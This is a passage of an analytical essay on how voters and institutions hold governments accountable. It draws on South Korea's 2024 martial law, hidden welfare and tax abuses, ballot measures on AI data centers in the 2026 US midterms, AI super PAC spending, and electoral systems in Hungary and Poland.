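On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to take power in a single step. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activity.

- **About 10:30 p.m.** Yoon declared martial law on live television. Within half an hour Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, publicly called the declaration wrong.
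- **About 11 p.m.** A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police blocked the Assembly's gates. Legislators climbed the fence, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed the climb and asked citizens to come.
- **Shortly before midnight.** Helicopters began landing special forces in the Assembly grounds.
- **About 12:30 a.m.** Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building. Staff held them back with piled furniture and fire extinguishers.
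- **About 1 a.m.** The 190 legislators who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The constitution required 151 votes, a majority of all 300 members.
- **Soon after 1 a.m.** Soldiers began to leave.
- **About 4:30 a.m.** Yoon announced that martial law would end, and the cabinet approved.

The motion to lift martial law in South Korea passed with 39 votes to spare, so keeping 40 more legislators outside would have defeated it. Thousands of people had come to the Assembly. Some helped legislators over the fence, and others stood in front of military vehicles. Soldiers also held back. Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the Special Warfare Command, later testified that President Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out, which his troops never did. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance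 and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. A government that relied on machines instead of soldiers would not face that kind of reluctance.

People could easily recognize the breach and knew that others would too. Yoon announced martial law himself, and the whole country heard at the same time. The declaration recalled 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in the city of Gwangju. The constitution specified what the Assembly could do about martial law, and everyone knew where the Assembly was.

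This fits Weingast's model well, and Han's early statement resembles the signal from the favored side that mattered so much in the laboratory experiments. Eighteen members of Yoon's party voted to end martial law. The motion would have passed without them, but their votes made it harder to dismiss as a partisan maneuver. *How Democracies Defend Themselves Against Authoritarianism*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, recommends a similar sequence, in which opposition legislators give a signal that unions, universities and professional associations can act on.

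The case also fits poorly with Weingast's model, which predicts that a ruler who expects united resistance will not provoke it. Yoon did provoke it, presumably because he misjudged how people would react, and the model does not account for that kind of mistake.

Unity among politicians didn't last. On December 7, all but three of the 108 legislators from Yoon's party refused to vote on impeachment, and the motion failed because too few legislators voted. A second motion passed on December 14 with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously on April 4, 2025, and Lee won the presidential election that June. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison and his former defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years. Both verdicts were open to appeal.

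### When nobody announces the abuse

A tax agency can lower the audit threshold for certain kinds of people without announcing it. Each person it selects receives a letter and doesn't know who else got one. In Weingast's terms, the targeted people (group A) may not know that they are a group, and everyone else (group B) has seen nothing.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how slowly resistance can take effect, although it used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual tax records, then demanded repayment from people whose actual earnings had varied. By early 2017 the press was reporting false debts, and members of an appeals tribunal were ruling that averaging didn't prove a debt existed. But the tribunal didn't publish these decisions and the government didn't appeal them, so they set no public precedent.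 Recipients kept contesting their debts one by one. The government abandoned averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court, and later agreed to refund about A$720 million.

### Making hidden steps visible

A public register of government AI systems is the simplest remedy. Outsiders know how many systems the Department of Veterans Affairs runs because American federal agencies publish yearly inventories. These inventories leave out intelligence agencies and national security systems, where secrecy is easiest to justify and abuse is hardest to detect. Registers also work only if officials fill them in. Britain made registration mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, and that November the *Guardian* reported that none had registered a system since.

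Even a complete register mostly shows which systems exist. To spot misuse, outsiders need to know when an agency changes a threshold, whom the system flags, and how often it is wrong, so requiring agencies to report changes and errors is probably more useful than listing more systems. Records of individual searches can be even more useful. In 2025 journalists at 404 Media used a search log from an Illinois police department to show that officers around the country were searching Flock's license plate network for immigration enforcement. A state audit then found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies, and Evanston, a Chicago suburb, ended its contract.

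Some systems have to stay partly secret, because fraudsters could use a published fraud threshold to avoid detection. Agencies can report on these systems to a legislative committee or an independent inspector instead of the public. Reporting to an inspector works only while the inspector is independent, and the Center for American Progress counts the firing of inspectors general among Donald Trump's early moves in his second term.

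Whistleblowers matter most where no reporting duty applies. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a risk-scoring model to choose some applications for checks. One of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned in a 2017 memo that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and the public learned of it only in 2020. Besides protection from dismissal, she needed someone outside the agency who was entitled to read the memo. The person who understands what an AI model is doing may work for its supplier, so a law that protects only civil servants would leave out some of the best witnesses.

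The Dutch scandal is also good evidence that disclosure can change what a government does. Two members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the story, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state began paying compensation. Parliament and the press forced the change without voters punishing the party that led the government. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat at the general election two months after the resignation, and he stayed in office.

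Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had a more mixed effect. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress ended that program in 2015. He also exposed surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets the agency collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. This surveillance also picks up some Americans' messages. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and again in 2024, when it widened the range of companies that must help. Snowden faced charges under the Espionage Act and settled in Russia.

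In Hungary, disclosure changed little. In July 2021 an international group of news outlets reported that someone had used Pegasus, a spyware program sold to governments, against Hungarian journalists. In November a senior legislator from Fidesz, the governing party, admitted that the interior ministry had bought it. The country's data protection authority found nothing unlawful, and in April 2022 Fidesz won another two-thirds majority. Spyware was only one issue in that election, and much of the media supported the government. But Hungarians who followed the story also had no independent authority to take it to, unlike Dutch reporters, who had a parliament willing to investigate.

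## What a two-party vote can say about AI policy

Hungarians who objected to Pegasus spyware could not vote on it alone in the 2022 election. They had to weigh it against the economy, the war in neighboring Ukraine and other issues when they chose a government. Americans who want a say in AI policy have the same problem, which political scientists call issue bundling. Voters have to express their views on many issues through one vote for one candidate.

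### One vote for many issues

Suppose a voter divides 10 points of importance among four issues, giving health care 4, abortion 3, immigration 2 and AI 1. The voter prefers the Democrats on health care and abortion and the Republicans on immigration and AI. The Democrats win this vote by 7 points to 3, even though the voter thinks they are wrong about AI. With the other weights unchanged, the voter would switch only if AI were worth more than 5 points, which would make it more important than health care.

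Politicians also learn very little from the result. A Democrat who studies the returns can't tell this voter from someone who agrees with the party on all four issues.

The same thing happens across an electorate. Say that 70 percent of voters favor mandatory safety tests for the largest AI models and 30 percent oppose them. One party promises the tests and the other promises to block them. Of all voters, 94 percent choose a party based on other issues. The remaining 6 percent would change parties over the tests, with 4 percent leaving the party that opposes them and 2 percent leaving the party that favors them. In an otherwise tied race, the party promising the tests gains 4 points, loses 2, and wins 52 to 48, a 4-point margin on an issue where voters favor its position by 40 points.

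Four points can decide a close race, but which party gains them depends entirely on the voters willing to switch. If they split 2 to 4 instead, the party with the unpopular position would win by 4 points even though 70 percent of voters disagreed with it. This can happen when the minority who support a position care about it much more than the majority who oppose it.

The margin can also fail to show the public's influence. If both parties take the same position on the tests, nobody has a reason to switch and the margin doesn't move. This is true whether both promise the tests, which gives the majority what it wants, or both refuse, which gives it nothing.

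### Asking the question separately

In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argue that when voters can only choose between candidates, policy on a particular issue can end up far from what most people want. Their remedy is the citizens' initiative, a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot, usually by collecting signatures. An initiative lets people vote on that issue separately. In the example above, the safety tests would pass by 70 to 30, and nobody would have to abandon their party to get them.

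Besley and Coate's evidence comes from a related case, the selection of utility regulators in American states. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) found that residential electricity prices were lower in states where voters elect these regulators than in states where the governor appoints them. Prices are nearly the only issue in a regulator's election, but they are one of many in a governor's race, and utilities care about them more than most voters do. These are elections to a narrow office rather than ballot questions, and states that elect regulators may differ in other ways that affect prices.

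Georgia elects the commissioners who regulate its utilities. In November 2025, a year after the state voted for Donald Trump, its voters removed two Republican commissioners in a campaign about power bills and data centers, though turnout was low.

In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), John Matsusaka tested ballot questions more directly by comparing state policy with majority opinion on ten issues in all fifty states. The two matched 59 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, and they matched noticeably more often in states that allow initiatives.

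Ballot initiatives can't reach all of AI policy. The United States has no national ballot question, and only about half the states let citizens propose laws. Federal law can preempt, or override, a state law that voters passed as easily as one a legislature passed. Whoever drafts the question also chooses its wording. And voters have to know what they want to stop, so a ballot question does little about an agency that quietly changes an audit threshold.

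### What voters told pollsters in November 2026

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 combined two kinds of vote that rarely occur together. Voters chose candidates for Congress, each with positions on many issues, and in dozens of communities they also voted separately on data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits part of their success to anger over data centers.

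Voters put other issues first in the congressional elections. About 4 in 10 told the Associated Press the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Roughly half said the cost of living and government corruption were crucial to their choice, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

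How much data centers mattered depends heavily on the question. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, collected the main polls:

| What voters told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|
| They opposed a data center in their community (CBS) | 76 percent |
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC) | 56 percent |
| AI data centers were crucial to their vote (AP) | about 25 percent |
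| Data centers were the most important issue in their vote (TrueDot.ai) | 3 percent |

People readily agree that an issue mattered when a pollster names it, and the 56 percent is low compared with other answers in the same NBC exit poll. Ninety percent called corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement.

TrueDot.ai measured this tendency in a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for. The pollsters asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." They asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of all respondents in that half, 33 percent reported an influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random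 split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

Even 33 percent is far more than the share whose vote would have changed, because many people who oppose data centers would have voted for the same party anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the clearest case of bundling in the midterms, in which most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Lundry gives the CBS figures for opposition as 62 percent of Republicans, 78 percent of independents and 87 percent of Democrats. An unwanted data center nearby mattered less to those Republicans than everything else the party offered, much as a violation of democratic norms did to most partisans in Graham and Svolik's experiment.

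### What happened when voters could judge data centers alone

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings that opened about 546 acres of rural land to data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly failed over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning, with about 80 percent of the vote. Wilmington is the seat of a heavily Republican county, so many of the people who rejected the rezonings presumably voted for Republican candidates on the same day.

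Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 41 local measures and found that voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of them. Ohio alone had 21, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Lundry's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, lists 47 measures, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. The totals differ because people disagree about which measures to include. For example, Ballotpedia's list has one about battery storage in Kansas, and Lundry's has general zoning rules that residents wanted to use against a data center.

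The restricting side took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes in Lundry's count. Its average share varied with the type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81 percent |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 percent |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78 percent |
| Temporary moratorium | 7 | 74 percent |
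| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 percent |
| Procedural rule that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51 percent |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 percent of the vote. It required large data centers to post a bond before receiving a tax break.

These results support Besley and Coate. When people voted on the question separately, they could oppose a data center without helping the other party, and large majorities did so in places with very different politics. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, about 83 percent voted to keep the city's ban, and in rural Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent voted for restrictions.

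The procedural measures did much worse. Harwood, North Dakota, voted on whether to require a public hearing and an outside review before approving large industrial projects. Lundry reports that about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted said no. Five small contests can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason for caution about putting AI safety on a ballot. Most proposed AI safety laws consist of procedures such as testing, reporting and outside audits, which voters may find harder to picture than a building next to their subdivision.

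The towns were also not a random sample, since residents gather signatures where opposition is already strong. And people object more to a nearby facility than to the industry as a whole. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent were opposed when asked about their own town.

### Did the issue win elections for Democrats?

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won important races. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt approvals of new data centers, defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships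 that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

The exit polls don't show whether data centers changed anyone's vote. CBS News (2026) reported that people in Ohio who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown, the Democrat, in the Senate race. But that would have happened even if everyone had simply voted for their own party. Nationally, CBS found that 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans oppose a local data center. In an electorate of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, that would be about 43 Democrats and 31 Republicans. If they all voted for their own party, opponents of data centers would favor the Democratic candidate by about 58 to 42.

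An exit poll commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power has the same weakness. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that the poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Voters can prefer a party on one issue without choosing it for that reason.

Voters nationwide also moved toward the Democrats. About 4 in 10 voters said they meant their vote for Congress to oppose Trump, according to the AP poll reported by EconoTimes. If Democratic candidates gained several points everywhere, a Democrat who campaigned against data centers would have gained them too, so a win in a close race would not show whether that position helped.

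A better test would compare similar Democrats who did and didn't emphasize the issue, as Malzahn and Hall compared election deniers with other Republicans on the same state's ballot. The nearest thing to such a test is an analysis of advertising data cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which found that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. That comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because Democrats facing difficult races in conservative states may have had more reason to pick an issue that appeals to Republicans. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, still believes the issue hurt Republicans. Its explanation is that nearly all candidates turned against data centers, which left Democrats little room to stand out.

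Before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly, *Reason* reports. Lundry thinks voters were angry about the cost of living, and that a data center was the part of the problem they could see and vote against. TrueDot.ai's polling on worries about data centers fits that view, with 23 percent naming higher electricity bills and 15 percent naming harms from AI.

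The issue probably helped some Democrats, but nobody has measured the effect well. If the 3 percent who named data centers as their most important issue had all switched in the same direction, and no one else had switched, the margin would have moved by 6 points. Many of them surely already backed the party they preferred on the issue, so the group's effect was smaller.

### The industry's own spending

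AI companies and their critics also tried to influence the election through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

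Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

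Both networks spent mainly on primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose and a well-funded campaign can make a larger difference. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending. Shortly before the general election, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

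Safe seats make a super PAC look more successful than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI groups. Fairshake told reporters it had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Backing a sure winner may still earn a legislator's gratitude, but it can't show that money changed the result or that voters liked the donor's policies.

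Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. It was the largest AI-related spending in a competitive general-election race, but Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Public First described the result as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan also reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost, including some backed by Public First. If Republicans lost whether their sponsors wanted more regulation or less, their party explains the losses better than AI policy does.

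### New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favor. Sledge's total for the two networks is a little lower, at $21.3 million, or about 42 percent of their spending on primaries.

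AI was more likely to influence votes in this race than in most. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it, and candidates in a Democratic primary agree on many of the issues that divide them from Republicans. A voter who cared about AI could therefore vote on that issue without helping Republicans.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't clearly a victory for Leading the Future or a defeat for AI regulation. Voters who wanted stricter rules could choose between at least two candidates based on experience, endorsements or anything else. In terms of the earlier example, when both sides promise the tests, the result can't show how many people want them. The race also doesn't show that money worked, because the candidate with more money from the AI networks lost.

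Leading the Future's spending may have discouraged other politicians from sponsoring AI bills. A state legislator considering one now knows that it could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but also that Public First might spend even more in response, so the effect is hard to judge. The fight seems to have made the industry more cautious. Sledge suggests that the race pushed the AI super PACs to step back from public view, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

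### Opposing a data center is not a position on AI

People can want AI companies to move quickly and still oppose a data center near their home. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55 percent of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. In the same group, 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose it.

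The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone who fears advanced AI might welcome a local data center for the tax revenue, reasoning that a ban would only send the developer to another county, where it would train the same model with the same safety tests, if any.

Open-ended answers also point to local concerns. The University of Massachusetts researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article asked 1,000 Americans about data centers in August 2026, and 65 percent opposed having one in their community. Asked to explain, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life. Respondents complained about noise, water and energy.

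The votes on data centers are even weaker evidence of how voters view executive misuse of AI. Residents who reject a rezoning may or may not object to police use of facial recognition or a model that selects people for tax audits. The 3 in 10 voters who named the state of democracy as the country's top issue expressed a more relevant concern, but Krishnarajan's experiments suggest that supporters of each party are often thinking of the other party's conduct. Voters who share a worry about democracy may therefore disagree about which use of AI threatens it.

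### When parties follow opinion

Public opinion can shape policy without deciding elections, because politicians try to anticipate it. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared state laws on 39 policies with estimates of opinion in each state. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Public attention to an issue, or salience, was among the factors that most improved the match.

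Data centers were practically a non-issue in 2025, according to *Reason*, but they became salient very quickly. By July 2026, attitudes toward them had grown more negative and more partisan within six months, Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*. In an August memo, Republican strategists reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." By the fall, in *Reason*'s judgment, Trump was perhaps the only national politician with anything good to say about them. A party that changes its position before the election gives voters less reason to punish it, so voters' influence on that position would be largely invisible in the results.

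That is good evidence against the view that bundling makes public opinion irrelevant. It also shows that getting a response took a visible local nuisance, a link to household bills, and majorities in both parties opposed to it. Safety testing involves neither a local nuisance nor a link to household bills, and an agency's secret use of AI can lack all three conditions until somebody exposes it.

Politicians can also respond to the most popular part of an issue and leave the rest alone. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. That incentive doesn't commit them to act, and the campaign promises that got the most attention, such as Hinojosa's, were about data centers and came from candidates for state office. Voters haven't made AI a priority for Washington,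 either. When TrueDot.ai asked what the federal government should concentrate on in 2027, 10 percent chose data centers, compared with 38 percent for the economy and 27 percent for grocery costs.

Trump also remains president, so an AI bill will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law that makes data centers pay for their own electricity would address the complaint voters raised most often, and Republicans whose constituents share that complaint would have a reason to support it. Congress could pass such a law without requiring any safety tests or restricting how federal agencies use AI.

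## Whether more parties make governments more accountable

Most Republicans who opposed a data center near their home still voted Republican in November 2026. One explanation is that the two-party system gave them no effective way to object except by helping the Democrats. If that is the main reason Americans so rarely punish their own side, voters in countries with more parties should punish abuses more readily.

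### The case for a nearer alternative

In the earlier example based on Graham and Svolik's model, with a Democrat at 3 and a Republican at 7, the Republican lost only the voters between 5 and 5.5 by promising to ignore court rulings. If a center-right party at 6 that respects the courts also runs, the line between its voters and the Republican's is at 6.5 without the promise and 8.5 with it. A conservative at 8, who would never have voted for the Democrat, therefore leaves the Republican for the center-right party when the Republican makes the promise.

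The new party has to be able to win seats, which plurality voting makes difficult. It also has to refuse to govern with the leader its voters rejected, because joining that leader's coalition after the election would leave the same prime minister in office with a new partner.

### An experiment in seven European countries

*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023) reports a candidate experiment, similar to the American one, in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine. In the autumn of 2021, each of 10,000 people made 20 choices between two candidates for their national legislature. The undemocratic positions included calls for the government to monitor critical social media posts and to discipline judges who criticize it.

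Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 7.8 points on average, or about one supporter in seven. The loss was largest in Sweden (10 points) and Poland (9.2), and smallest in Spain and Ukraine (6 to 7). The comparable American figure was 11.7 points, so people used to choosing among many parties were no stricter than Americans.

That is evidence against blaming the two-party system alone, but it isn't decisive. The two experiments used different violations, and the American penalty was much smaller in realistic contests. The Europeans also saw only two candidates at a time, so the experiment can't show how many would have abandoned an offending candidate if they had a more appealing third option.

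Differences within countries were much larger than differences between them. Two groups were especially lenient:

- **Supporters of the nationalist or populist right**, such as Alternative for Germany, Vox in Spain and the Sweden Democrats. They punished most violations only 50 to 70 percent as heavily as mainstream voters did. For monitoring social media posts, the figure was 54 percent.
- **People who don't vote.** In Estonia, Germany, Poland and Sweden, they punished violations a third to half as heavily as the mainstream. In Serbia and Ukraine they were as strict as anyone else, possibly because they had stopped voting in protest at unfair elections.

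No group rewarded candidates for being undemocratic. Svolik and colleagues conclude that the right-wing voters cared less about democracy, rather than caring unusually strongly about immigration or family policy. If so, adding parties would do little to change their votes, because even a small policy difference can outweigh a weak attachment to democracy.

Sweden also shows that a multiparty country can be polarized. On immigration, 37 percent of Swedes took a left-wing position and 36 percent a right-wing one, and many on both sides were willing to excuse undemocratic conduct to get the policy they wanted. Voters in the middle were stricter, which helps explain why the country as a whole did best.

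### Who is responsible in a coalition

Single-party governments have more of what political scientists call clarity of responsibility, which means that voters can tell who is responsible for a decision. Suppose instead that three parties govern together and the police start scanning protesters' faces. The prime minister's party blames the interior minister, who belongs to a smaller party. The smaller party replies that the whole cabinet approved the plan, and the third party claims it objected in private. Voters who want to punish someone for the scanning don't know whom to blame.

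A party that has to share power may be unable to do what its voters asked. Checking whether parties keep their election promises is one way to measure part of this problem. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 promises that were specific enough to test, from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Governing parties at least partly kept a clear majority of their promises, and parties governing alone kept the most.

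A 2016 manuscript by Thomson and colleagues, which covers 54 of the campaigns, gives detailed figures for promises kept at least in part:

| Governing parties | Promises kept at least partly |
|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 59 percent |
| United Kingdom, single-party majorities | 86 percent |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 87 percent |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 68 percent |

After adjusting for economic growth, time in office and other differences, the researchers found that the odds of keeping a promise were about two-thirds lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government. If a party governing alone kept 80 percent of its promises (odds of 4 to 1), an otherwise similar party in a coalition would keep about 58 percent.

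Within coalitions, the prime minister's party kept more of its promises than its partners did. Controlling the relevant ministry made no detectable difference to whether a party kept a promise, so voters who blame the minister's party for a broken promise may well be blaming the wrong party.

The pledge study is weaker evidence for a two-party system than it first appears. American presidents' parties at least partly kept a little over 60 percent of their promises, about the same as some coalition parties. Sweden's Social Democrats kept a far larger share while governing without a majority in a multiparty parliament. One party can therefore be clearly in charge of the government without controlling the legislature.

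Coalitions can also make themselves easier to judge by writing down what they intend to do. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a foundation, found that the German coalition formed in 2013 had fully carried out 64 percent of the 188 promises in its agreement and partly carried out another 15 percent. But the parties negotiated that agreement after the election, so voters could not consider it when they cast their ballots.

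A party can also keep its promises without respecting limits on its power, for example by promising to bring the courts under its control and then doing so. Such a promise is easiest to keep when the party governs alone.

### How Hungary's election rules helped Orbán, then removed him

Hungary had many opposition parties in the 2010s, which made Viktor Orbán harder to remove. Hungarians cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a national party list. Scheppele (2022) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* how this system turned modest vote shares into two-thirds majorities, which can amend the constitution.

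Orbán's party, Fidesz, won its first such majority in 2010 under rules dating from 1989. It then cut parliament to 199 seats, of which 106 went to districts. It redrew the districts in its own favor and abolished the runoff, so a candidate could win with far less than half the vote if the opposition was divided. In 2014 Fidesz took 91 percent of the districts with 45 percent of the vote.

Fidesz also changed how list seats compensate parties for votes that elected nobody. Suppose candidate X beats candidate Y by 400 votes to 200. Under the old rules, Y's party could add its 200 losing votes to its list total. Under the new rules, X's party also adds 199 votes, because X needed only 201 to win. This bonus for winners was worth five or six seats in each of the next three elections, and without it Fidesz would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority each time.

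| Year | Winner | Share of vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53 percent | 68 percent |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45 percent | 67 percent |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49 percent | 67 percent |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54 percent | 68 percent |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53 percent | 71 percent |

Writing on Verfassungsblog after the 2014 election, Scheppele judged that Fidesz would probably have won an ordinary majority under any electoral system. Hungary's electoral rules gave it the extra seats it needed to amend the constitution on its own.

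In 2022 six Hungarian opposition parties, five from the center and left plus the formerly far-right Jobbik, agreed on a single candidate in each district. Together they received a million fewer votes than they had won separately in 2018, mostly because Jobbik's voters switched to Fidesz. Pro-government media and generous spending before the election helped Orbán, but many conservatives also refused to support an alliance that included the left.

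Péter Magyar, a center-right lawyer who had spent twenty years in Fidesz, offered Hungarian voters a different choice. His party, Tisza, became Orbán's main rival in 2024. On April 12, 2026, Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. Turnout reached a record 79.56 percent.

In *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, Hispán (2026), the rapporteur for the Council of Europe's observers, attributes Fidesz's decline to economic stagnation, high inflation, worsening public services and a 2024 scandal over a pardon. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, also credits Magyar's campaign in the countryside, where electoral rules gave each vote more weight. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026),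 which also judges that Fidesz's AI-generated propaganda failed to persuade voters.

The winner-take-all districts that had magnified Orbán's victories also magnified his defeat in 2026, as Washington Monthly's *How Viktor Orban Got Rolled by His Own Gerrymander* (2026) points out. In 2022, Scheppele had expected that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. He still controlled them when he lost, and had redrawn many districts two years earlier.

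Hungary gives both sides of the argument some support. Conservatives abandoned Orbán once they had an acceptable alternative close to their own views, as supporters of more parties would expect. But that alternative won so decisively because the rest of the opposition largely stood aside. Only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990. Left-wing voters backed a man they disagreed with on many issues, and no left-wing party now sits in parliament.

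Tisza's two-thirds majority also let it remove officials whom Orbán had appointed for terms of up to twelve years. Heitzer (2026) reported in *Ungarn* that by August Magyar had forced out senior Orbán loyalists, including the country's president. Removing them may restore independent institutions, but it requires Hungarians to trust another government with the power to rewrite the constitution alone.

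### What Poland's change of government could undo

Poland elects the lower house of its parliament proportionally, so the nationalist Law and Justice party never came close to the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. It still took over public media, the prosecution service and much of the judiciary from 2015 to 2023.

In October 2023 Law and Justice still won the most votes, about 35 percent. But three opposition alliances together won 248 of the 460 seats and formed a government under Donald Tusk. The alliances had run separately, so a voter who was tired of Law and Justice but disliked Tusk could choose Third Way, an alliance of centrists and rural conservatives. This is close to what supporters of more parties hope for.

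Tusk's government quickly replaced the management of public television and the country's top prosecutor, and it regained access to European Union funds. Restoring the courts was harder because the president, an ally of Law and Justice, can veto laws. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes cast, or 276 if every member votes. The coalition narrowly lost the 2025 presidential election. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) reports that judges loyal to Law and Justice also still dominated the Constitutional Tribunal, and it finds only modest gains three years into the government's four-year term.

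Removing a government is evidently easier than undoing its work. Scheppele cites research finding that 90 percent of democracies that recovered from an authoritarian episode in the last thirty years entered another within five years. Polish voters also face a version of the coalition problem. They can see that the courts remain unreformed, but have to work out whether to blame the parties in government, the president or the judges.

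### Reforms proposed for the United States

American reformers have proposed three main ways of giving voters more than two useful choices.

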